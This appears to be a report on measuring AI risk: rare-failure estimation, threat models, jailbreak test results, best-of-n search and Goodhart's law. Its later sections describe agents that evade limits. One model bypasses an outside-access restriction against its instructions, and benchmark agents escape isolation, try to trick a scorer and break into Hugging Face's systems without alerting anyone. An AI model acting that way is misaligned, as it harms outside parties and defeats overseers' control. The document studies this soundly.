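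The method works only if the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Otherwise, the estimate misses some of the harm. The copy must also stay fairly close to the original, or a few answers with very large weights can dominate the sum and make the estimate unstable. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the altered copy with the original and search for the settings that give the most stable estimates.

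They also show why one answer per query is not enough. They gave 313 undisguised harmful requests from a public benchmark to five safety-trained models. For each request, they collected 10,000 random answers, plus the one answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Another model judged which answers were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

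| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B counts every request that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, whether it produced one or thousands, so most of the model's answers may still have been harmless. The other 26% of requests may not be safe either, because by the rule of three, a request with no harmful answers in 10,000 tries could still have a harm probability of up to 0.0003. The number of samples can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 answers per request.

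Importance sampling generally matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. This is good evidence for the method in that range, but much lower probabilities are harder to check because even 10,000 ordinary samples give an imprecise estimate to compare against. For instance, ten harmful answers in 10,000 would be consistent with any true probability from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which no feasible number of ordinary samples could confirm.

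Harmful requests are also a poor guide to accidents. The researchers came closer to the subject when they tested two other failures, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each, they used twenty innocent but leading questions, because a typical innocent prompt has a negligible chance of producing either failure. Importance sampling did at least as well as ordinary sampling at every sample size, with the largest gains where failures were rarer. The researchers would like future work to simulate the prompts that ordinary users send and estimate failure rates on those, which is the estimate needed for accidents. Their method also requires the model's weights, so outside auditors can't use it on a model they can reach only through a chat window.

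### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Angell and colleagues' method estimates the risk from a query that the tester already has. A developer also wants to know about queries that nobody has sent yet, and Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the riskiest of them will be. They start with each test query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

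$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then in the upper tail

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ queries, they extend the line to the point where $S = 1/n$ and convert the score there back to a probability.

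For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.001. Between those points, $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the line stays straight, $-\ln p$ falls by another quarter of its value with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%.

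For each of several dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They then used small samples of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger samples. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over the full range of test and deployment sizes. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a developer who relied on a single forecast could be badly wrong.

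Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. This suggests that typical queries don't predict the riskiest ones well.

Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary use because nobody is trying to cause harm. Companies set up a model for a particular job with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "you are a medical assistant". The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts and asked the model questions with two possible answers, one of which showed a trait such as seeking power or resisting being switched off. They forecast the highest probability of the answer showing the trait with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the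 simpler method. They caution that a model's choice between two options may not reflect its behavior on open-ended tasks.

The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test. The researchers expect the forecasts to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. But in 1993, Butler and Finelli saw little reason to think that a statistical model accurate at moderate failure rates would stay accurate at extremely low ones, and no practical experiment could check whether it did.

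### Four assumptions and what breaks them

A failure rate measured in a test applies to real use only if the test inputs resemble real ones, the trials are independent, the system and its users stay the same, and someone recognises the failures.

For ordinary software, the first assumption mainly concerns the environment the software runs in. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. With language models, wording alone can greatly change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, as different users might. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request for help with spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability of giving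 a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording.

Suppose users choose among the 25 rewordings at random, and only the worst one ever produces a harmful answer. The average probability would be 19%/25, or 0.76%, about 8,000 times the figure for the original. So a developer who tests one phrasing of each request can be wrong about the average as well as the worst case, even if every request in the test is one that users really make. Past traffic helps because it includes the range of phrasings that people use. Angell and colleagues also found that estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the highest risks among the other 70% well, although a random split probably put versions of the same request in both groups.

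Trials are not independent when they repeat the same questions and the model answers each question in much the same way every time. If 3,000 trials without a failure consist of 300 such questions asked ten times each, they provide about as much evidence as 300 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. Angell and colleagues collected more than three million answers from each model, but to only 313 requests. This is much stronger evidence about those requests than about how the model would respond to a new one.

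The independence assumption also matters when a developer uses a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. If the first gives a wrong answer to one query in a thousand and the second overlooks one wrong answer in a thousand, independent failures would give a combined failure rate of one in a million. However, Knight and Leveson's result suggests that both models may fail on the same queries. If the second overlooks 10% of the wrong answers the first actually gives, the combined rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

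A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that fixing one fault can introduce another, possibly worse, and that the only way to be confident this hasn't happened seems to be to run the new version for a long time. Strictly speaking, every update to a language model therefore resets the count of failure-free trials. At a million queries a day, supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million takes three days without a failure. Supporting one in a billion takes more than eight years, and most developers will have replaced the model long before then.

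People who find that a model handles easy questions well may also start to trust it with hard ones, which would raise its failure rate even if the model didn't change. Insurers who set prices from past losses similarly rely on conditions staying the same. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities during deployment and update the forecast accordingly. This makes the forecast less vulnerable to gradual change, though measurements can't reveal a change that hasn't started.

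Finally, testers can count only the failures they recognise. If reviewers notice half of the failures, $n$ trials with no recorded failure support an upper bound of only about $6/n$ on the failure rate, rather than the $3/n$ given by the rule of three. Language model failures are particularly hard to recognise, because people often ask questions they don't know the answer to, and so can't tell when the model gets it wrong.

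Comparisons with human drivers have the same problem. American drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, but Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that the true figure is about 103. A self-driving fleet that recorded every injury and had 90 per 100 million miles would look worse than human drivers even though it was safer.

False alarms cause the opposite error. Suppose the judge in Angell and colleagues' experiment wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, at random. Then about 63% of perfectly safe requests would appear to produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. That error rate is hypothetical, so this doesn't show that their 74.0% is wrong. But the rarer the failure, the more accurate the judge has to be, and the researchers list the judge as a possible source of error. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a similar point about simulated tests that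 are easy to run in large numbers. Once the number of trials is no longer the main limit, confidence depends more on whether the test equipment works and whether it can tell right outputs from wrong ones.

Even a perfect judge can only apply the definition of failure it is given. Bloomfield and Rushby trace all failures of modern aircraft to mistakes in working out what the system needed to do to be safe. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the safety analysis had not dealt with the danger from a single faulty sensor. Software that does what its specification requires will pass any test based on that specification, however many times engineers run it.

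## Deliberate misuse: what a guarantee against an adversary must say

Deliberate misuse requires a guarantee that holds against an adversary, and the strength of that guarantee depends on the adversary it specifies. "Nobody can get burglary advice from this chatbot" might mean that a teenager tried for ten minutes and failed, or that a team of experts tried for a year and failed.

### The parts of a threat model

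A change to the opponent's goal, access, knowledge or budget in the threat model changes what the guarantee promises.

An attacker who wants one harmful answer has an easier goal than one who needs reliable help with a long project. Testers often look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works on many harmful requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a method that makes the model as helpful as it would be without safeguards. A developer who has ruled out jailbreaks that restore the model's full helpfulness may not have ruled out those that pass the 75% threshold,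 and neither result rules out an attacker getting a single harmful answer by luck.

Access matters because a company can put filters around a model on its own servers and ban customers who keep making suspicious requests, but someone who downloads the model's weights, the numbers that define it, can switch the filters off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, adds that people can cheaply remove a downloaded model's trained refusals, and that the developer can't patch the copies. So a guarantee for the hosted version doesn't apply to the downloaded one.

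An adversary's knowledge includes both the subject of the request and the defences around the model, and the budget includes both money and time. The adversary in Clymer and colleagues' example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One built around that novice would not cover a criminal gang with a million dollars and a trained chemist.

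### Three forms of guarantee

A developer can promise that no input in a stated set will succeed, whatever the opponent's budget. Image classifiers have guarantees of this form. Their certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which a proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer under every alteration up to a stated size. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that DensePure, a leading method at the time, had a certified accuracy on a standard collection of photographs of 77.8% for very small alterations and 54.6% for alterations three times as large, still too small for people to see. The best ordinary classifier scored 91.0% on unaltered pictures. For a chatbot, the set would have to contain every conversation an opponent could start.

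Another form of guarantee limits the chance of success within a budget. If $E$ is the effort an opponent needs for a first success, the developer claims that

$$\Pr[E \le e] \le \varepsilon,$$

for instance that an expert with 100 hours has at most a 1% chance. Weaknesses may still exist, and an expert with 1,000 hours might find one.

A developer can also state the expected effort an attacker needs to succeed for the first time. This figure is easy to communicate but can hide early successes. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding after one hour and otherwise needs 1,000 hours. The expected effort is about 900 hours, but if fifty people try independently for an hour each, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one succeeds.

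### Effort in place of operating time

The idea of measuring security by effort goes back at least to Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*. Reliability engineers ask how long a system will run before it fails. That question works badly for deliberate attacks, since a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. An attacker can also practise on a different system, or offer an employee a bribe, where the chance of success depends on the size of the bribe and hardly at all on time. Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed to replace operating time with the effort an attacker spends, which would combine money, time, skill and experience. The basic quantity is the chance that the system resists an attack of effort $e$:

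$$R(e) = \Pr[E > e].$$

The budget-limited guarantee bounds $1 - R(e)$ at one value of $e$, and the expected effort is the area under the whole curve $R(e)$, $\int_0^\infty R(e)\,de$.

A system's owner will also want to know the chance of a breach in the coming year, which requires a forecast of how much effort attackers will put in. Littlewood and colleagues kept that forecast separate because they thought it more natural to treat security as a system's ability to resist a given effort than to average over everything attackers might do.

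The arithmetic is simplest if each hour of attack has the same small chance of success. Then $R(e) = \exp(-\lambda e)$, where $\lambda$ is the success rate per hour, and the rule of three applies. If testers attack for 300 hours without success, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the expected effort needed for a successful attack is at least 100 hours. An attacker with ten hours could still have up to a 9.5% chance of success.

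Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the rate would stay constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so the rate may fall as those run out, but they also learn from failed attempts, so it may rise. The two effects might cancel out, though nobody had the data to tell. There might also be some chance that even unlimited effort would fail. In that case the expected effort is infinite, even if many attackers would succeed within an hour, so the average is useless as a measure.

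A deeper problem is that no fixed profile of attacks exists, because part of an attacker's job is to invent attacks no one has thought of. The owner and the attacker will also disagree about the odds of a breach, because the owner knows the system but not what attackers will try, while the attacker knows her plans but not which will work. The owner may also fail to notice some breaches.

It is also unclear how to add up the efforts of several attackers. If they are independent and the success rate is constant, only their total effort matters, so a thousand people trying for an hour each are as dangerous as one person trying for a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues questioned this, since attackers may all try the same few ideas or learn from one another. Even an attacker who fails could rule out most of a system's possible passwords and sell that knowledge to the next attacker.

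Effort is also hard to measure. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, ran two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and the attacker's reward. Littlewood and colleagues advised starting with systems that need only modest security, because only those would have enough breaches to study. The safeguards on the most capable AI models need a high level of security.

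### Ten weaknesses, nine repaired

Suppose a system has ten weaknesses, each of which causes an accidental failure about once a day, and the developer repairs nine of them. Accidental failures fall from about ten a day to about one.

Now suppose an attacker knows of 1,000 places where a weakness might be. She checks them in random order, one a minute, and recognises a weakness when she sees it. With $N$ places and $k$ weaknesses, the expected number of checks until she finds one is

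$$\frac{N+1}{k+1}.$$

That is 91 checks before the repairs and about 500 after them, so the repairs delay her by about seven hours. The table compares the two situations.

| Measure | Ten weaknesses | One weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental failures per day | 10 | 1 |
| Expected checks to first success | 91 | 500 |
| Chance of success within 100 checks | 65% | 10% |
| Chance of success within 1,000 checks | 100% | 100% |
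| "No input succeeds" | False | False |

The repairs protect against an attacker who gives up after 100 checks, but they don't stop one who is willing to make all 1,000. Every repair reduces accidental failures by the same amount, one a day, but the first nine only delay the patient attacker, while the tenth would stop her completely.

Even the extra search time may slow only the first attacker. If she publishes what she found, the next attacker needs a single check. Littlewood and colleagues expected breaches to come in clusters for this reason, with many following the first with little effort.

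*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that an adversary refused by one model will probably try others, so the security of all of them depends heavily on the weakest. If nine companies harden their models and the tenth doesn't, the adversary is delayed until they find the tenth. But each failed attempt gives the companies another chance to notice them, and the weakest model may also be the least useful.

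### The case for expected harm

One objection to having a separate kind of guarantee for misuse is that expected harm is the right measure for both misuse and accidents if a developer can estimate how many attackers there are, what they will try and how often they will succeed.

Clymer and colleagues show how such an estimate could work. They calculate expected annual harm as

$$H = a\,D \int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt,$$

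where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from a success, $f(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to persist, and $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt of length $t$ succeeds. Safeguards reduce $p(t)$ by wasting attackers' time. For example, suppose a novice with an unprotected model would need 100 days for a 5% chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days. The novice now needs 160 days for the same 5% chance, and anyone who would give up sooner never reaches it. The developer estimates the 60 days by paying a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards. It then subtracts the harm that would have happened without the AI and checks whether the remainder is below an agreed threshold.

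Attackers choose what to do after the developer has chosen the defence. Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse a system, 90 by one route and 10 by another, and half succeed on either route, making 50 successes. If the developer closes the first route and we assume the old probabilities still hold, we would expect five successes. But if the 90 people switch to the second route, there will still be 50. If 60 of them give up and the other 30 switch, there will be 20. The old frequencies aren't enough to predict the number of successes, because the defence changes how many people try each route.

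Clymer and colleagues' model assumes a fixed number of misuse attempts a year, and their simulation of a newly released jailbreak assumes that the release doesn't attract more. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative. That seems possible for the number of attempts, since the developer can assume a high figure. It is harder for the choice of attack, because a conservative assumption has to cover the best attack that attackers could find, and identifying that attack already requires an adversarial analysis.

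A good deal of the objection survives, though. Expected harm is still a reasonable basis for decisions if the calculation includes the attackers' response. Let $d$ be the defence, $\theta$ a type of attacker with a particular goal, skill and budget, and $x_\theta(d)$ the attack that this type would choose against $d$. If $n(d)$ attackers try, the expected harm is

$$H(d) = n(d)\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L\big(d,\,x_\theta(d)\big)\big].$$

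The developer averages over types of attacker and, for each type, has to work out what an intelligent opponent would do. Adversarial risk for image classifiers combines an average and a maximum in much the same way.

The outer average, taken over possible attackers, is hard to avoid because few defences could withstand unlimited effort, so someone has to decide which attackers are likely enough to plan for. A guarantee that holds against an expert for 100 hours is much more useful if most would-be attackers are novices with only a weekend to spend. Clymer and colleagues already combine worst-case and average-case reasoning. They estimate how hard the safeguards are to beat by having people try to beat them, and they rely on expert judgement for the number of attackers and the damage they would do. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

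They also expect safeguards to weaken as more people look for ways around them, so their hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and fixes any problem within a month. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared. That is enough time to respond when the harm takes an attacker months of work, but they leave open how to handle harms that need only a few requests.

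### The record of safeguards under attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models in partnership with their developers, reported in 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, though some took much more effort than others. In tests of safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart, experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to defeat the second's. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. But these tests covered only two systems in one of the most heavily defended fields. The institute found much less progress in other fields, in downloadable models and among some developers, and a few harmful requests got answers without any jailbreak.

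More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, scores on a standard test of capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an extreme case in the board game Go. An opponent trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a program stronger than any human, beat KataGo in 97% of games.

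In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

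Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026. They combined known attack methods into 1,000 jailbreaks at random and had experts assemble another 500 from the same components. The table shows how many were universal and the estimated cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | Random (of 1,000) | Expert-guided (of 500) | Cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
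| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expertise raised the share of jailbreaks that were universal from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with FAR.AI's own tools, so they aren't market prices, and the $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. By the rule of three, a result of zero in 1,000 random attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to three in 1,000.

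The zeros also apply only to a limited attacker, because Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the model does. An earlier round of their tests found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although the UK institute's experts found one in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain some of the difference, if the two teams tested different versions. But both results could be correct for the same version, because the teams represented different kinds of attacker.

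### Why testers get extra advantages

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a developer can't conclude that nobody could cause harm with a model just because its own testers couldn't, since a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers. They therefore propose giving testers advantages that outsiders lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the system with weaker safeguards. They would also keep the testers separate from the people who build the defences, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

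Suppose five testers spend 200 hours each on a model, and after its release 10,000 people each spend an hour trying to break it. The public has then put in ten times as much effort as the testers. If knowing the safeguards makes a tester ten times as fast, the two efforts are roughly equal, assuming that hours of effort simply add up, which Littlewood and colleagues questioned. Nobody knows how many hours of public effort an informed tester's hour is worth, so developers have reason to give testers ample time and information.

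If testers fail even with these advantages, that is stronger evidence of safety than if they had failed without them. Their success is harder to interpret, because an outsider might not have managed it. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations which are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. Shah and colleagues say that red teams can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

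## Capable agents that find failures by searching, without malice

An AI agent can put the same pressure on a safeguard as an attacker does, even if nobody intends harm. It only has to consider many ways of doing its job and keep the one that scores best. If breaking a rule improves the score, the more options the agent considers, the more likely it is to break the rule.

Suppose a haulage company asks an agent to plan its deliveries. One in 10,000 of the plans it might produce violates a safety rule by skipping the drivers' rest breaks, and those plans are the fastest. If the agent produces one plan and uses it, it will violate the rule 0.01% of the time, but if it produces 10,000 plans and uses the fastest, it will violate the rule about 63% of the time.

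### Best-of-n selection

Researchers call this method best-of-n selection. If a share $p$ of plans break the rule, and all of them outscore every plan that keeps it, the agent breaks the rule whenever at least one of its $n$ samples does. The chance of that is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

The same formula gives the chance of at least one failure in $n$ queries, but the consequences differ. A chatbot that fails on one query in 10,000 still gives 9,999 good answers, whereas an agent that searches 10,000 plans discards the good ones and carries out the bad one.

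Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive a more general formula that doesn't require the rule-breaking plans to score best. If a share $u$ of plans fall below some point in the ranking, all $n$ samples fall below it with probability $u^n$. So if the rule-breaking plans occupy the stretch of the ranking from $u$ to $u+p$, the agent picks one of them with probability

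$$(u+p)^n - u^n.$$

The table applies this to the haulage company, with $p$ at one in 10,000.

| Plans compared | Rule-breaking plans score best | They rank just below the top 1% | Scores have nothing to do with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.37% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.0004% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | About 0 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | About 0 | 0.01% |

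Search is therefore dangerous only to the extent that rule-breaking plans score well. When they score fairly well but not best, a modest search makes a breach 37 times as likely, while a thorough search finds better plans that follow the rule. A developer who tests an agent with a small search could overestimate or underestimate how likely it is to break the rule with a large one.

Best-of-n selection can't make any outcome more than $n$ times as likely as before, because the agent can only pick a plan that is among its $n$ samples. Researchers more often measure how far selection moves the distribution as a whole. Their usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become and averages it over the new distribution. If $\pi$ is the original distribution and $\pi^{(n)}$ the distribution after selection, then

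$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi\big) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With natural logarithms, the bound is 3.6 for $n = 100$ and 8.2 for $n = 10{,}000$. Many earlier papers treated it as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound, and sometimes a very loose one. If a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, selection can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the truth when every output is improbable.

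A small KL divergence is a poor safety guarantee because it is an average, although developers like it because it suggests that a model has kept its abilities. For the rule that one plan in 10,000 breaks, we could not exclude a violation rate of 47% if we knew only that the divergence was at most 3.6, but we could exclude anything above 1% if we knew that the agent picks the best of 100 samples. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) connects the two measures with a family of bounds on the Rényi divergence, which generalises the KL divergence. As the order $\alpha$ of the Rényi divergence approaches 1, the bound becomes the KL bound. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the bound rises towards $\log n$, which corresponds to the $n$-fold limit on any outcome.

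### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *New paper* (2018), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists four ways this can happen, taken from researcher Scott Garrabrant's classification. Each involves a proxy, something measurable (such as predicted delivery time) that stands in for the real goal (such as a well-run delivery service).

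Regressional failures occur because selecting for the proxy also selects for errors in it. The plan with the shortest predicted time is likely to be a good plan, but the predicted time is likely to be too optimistic. If the errors follow a bell curve and vary as much as the true times do, on average half of the winning plan's apparent advantage is error.

Extremal failures occur when the highest-scoring options are fundamentally different from ordinary ones. Among typical delivery plans, the faster ones have better routes, but the fastest leave out drivers' rest breaks. Causal failures come from acting on something that accompanies the goal without causing it. A company might shorten every depot's paperwork because its punctual depots file short reports. In adversarial failures, someone with a different goal manipulates the proxy. A subcontractor might report false delivery times to win more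 routes.

The haulage agent's breach is an extremal failure, and only adversarial failures involve an opponent. Garrabrant argues more broadly that any optimisation, adversarial or not, can make very unlikely outcomes likely. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* refers to him when it discusses being optimised against.

He also argues that strong optimisation magnifies small errors in the objective. Suppose a plan gains 10 points for speed by skipping the drivers' rest breaks, and the company sets the penalty at 9.9 points when it should have been 10.1. If the agent compares a handful of plans whose scores differ by several points for other reasons, the error hardly matters. If it searches until it has found nearly the best plan with breaks and nearly the best without, the error leads it to choose the plan without breaks.

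A checker that rejects rule-breaking plans helps, but the agent then searches for plans that pass the checker. Suppose the checker catches 99% of violations. The share of plans that break the rule undetected falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million, and an agent that compares 10,000 plans breaks the rule 1% of the time instead of 63%. But an agent that compares a million plans is back at 63%, so a checker with a fixed 1% miss rate offsets only a hundredfold increase in the number of plans compared.

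### A model that kept trying

In practice, agents usually try something, see what happens and try again, rather than draw thousands of complete plans and rank them. If they persist, the effect is similar. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

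In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour getting past a restriction on outside access. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. Nothing suggests that the model wanted to harm anyone. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but the results were good enough that six later record-setting entries cited them.

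Persistence can greatly affect whether a model gets past a restriction. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a model that gives up after three attempts succeeds about 3% of the time, and one that makes 300 succeeds about 95% of the time. Real attempts won't be independent, because a model may repeat a mistake or learn from it. Even so, a restriction that held against the earlier models would have looked secure in tests, mostly because those models stopped early.

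OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, where its models had been more likely to forget them. It also added a monitor that reviews the session as a whole and can interrupt it, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome nobody would approve. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

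That is encouraging, but OpenAI was checking its own work on situations it already knew about, and it gives no failure rates. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and that developers must also monitor models in use and be able to stop them.

### The Hugging Face incident

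In the same month, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

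OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a test program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which means many of the agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

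Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had described the goal as stealing the benchmark's solutions. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and the solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

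The agents also wrongly expected the scorer to examine how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the scorer would have accepted answers they had already worked out, so they did not need the information they were looking for when they attacked another company.

Many of the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, which makes this a case of misalignment rather than an accident. Ethical doubts seldom changed what they did. One agent refused to take part because the activity looked malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner, and the agent that had suggested it complied. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

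The scoring may have encouraged this. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found that an agent that could not solve its task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Under such a rule, any chance of cheating successfully is worth taking. If a pass earns 1 point, an honest failure earns 0 and getting caught costs $F$ points, then cheating pays when the chance of success $c$ satisfies

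$$c > \frac{F}{1+F}.$$

With no penalty, cheating raises an agent's expected score if it has any chance of working. With a penalty of 9 points, it does so only if it works more than 90% of the time. Knox thinks the grading was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. It can't be the whole explanation, because some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for the others.

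Wijk and colleagues describe several limits of their investigation. OpenAI set the dates in scope, agreed a list of seven questions with them and could redact anything that was not public, though they say it redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They spent six days at the company. They could not run the internal research model that made up about 95% of the agents involved. How its behaviour arose in training was out of scope, as was whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. There were so many records that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, and the investigators cannot exclude the possibility that it misled them. The count of about 700 attackers comes from records that cover most of the activity, so it is more reliable than the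 finding on motive, which depends on how an AI interpreted other AIs' reasoning.

### The case for and against an adversarial standard

Such agents differ from attackers in an important way. Let $U(x)$ be how well an action $x$ serves the agent's task and $L(x)$ the harm it does. An attacker who wants to cause as much harm as possible picks the action with the highest $L$. The agent picks the action with the highest $U$, so

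$$L\big(\arg\max_x U(x)\big) \le \max_x L(x).$$

If an action's harmfulness is unrelated to how well it achieves the task, the action an agent chooses is on average no more harmful than an ordinary one. The agent looks for ways around a rule only when the rule blocks its goal. It will leave a hospital's records alone if they don't help with its task, whereas an attacker who wants those records will keep looking for a way in.

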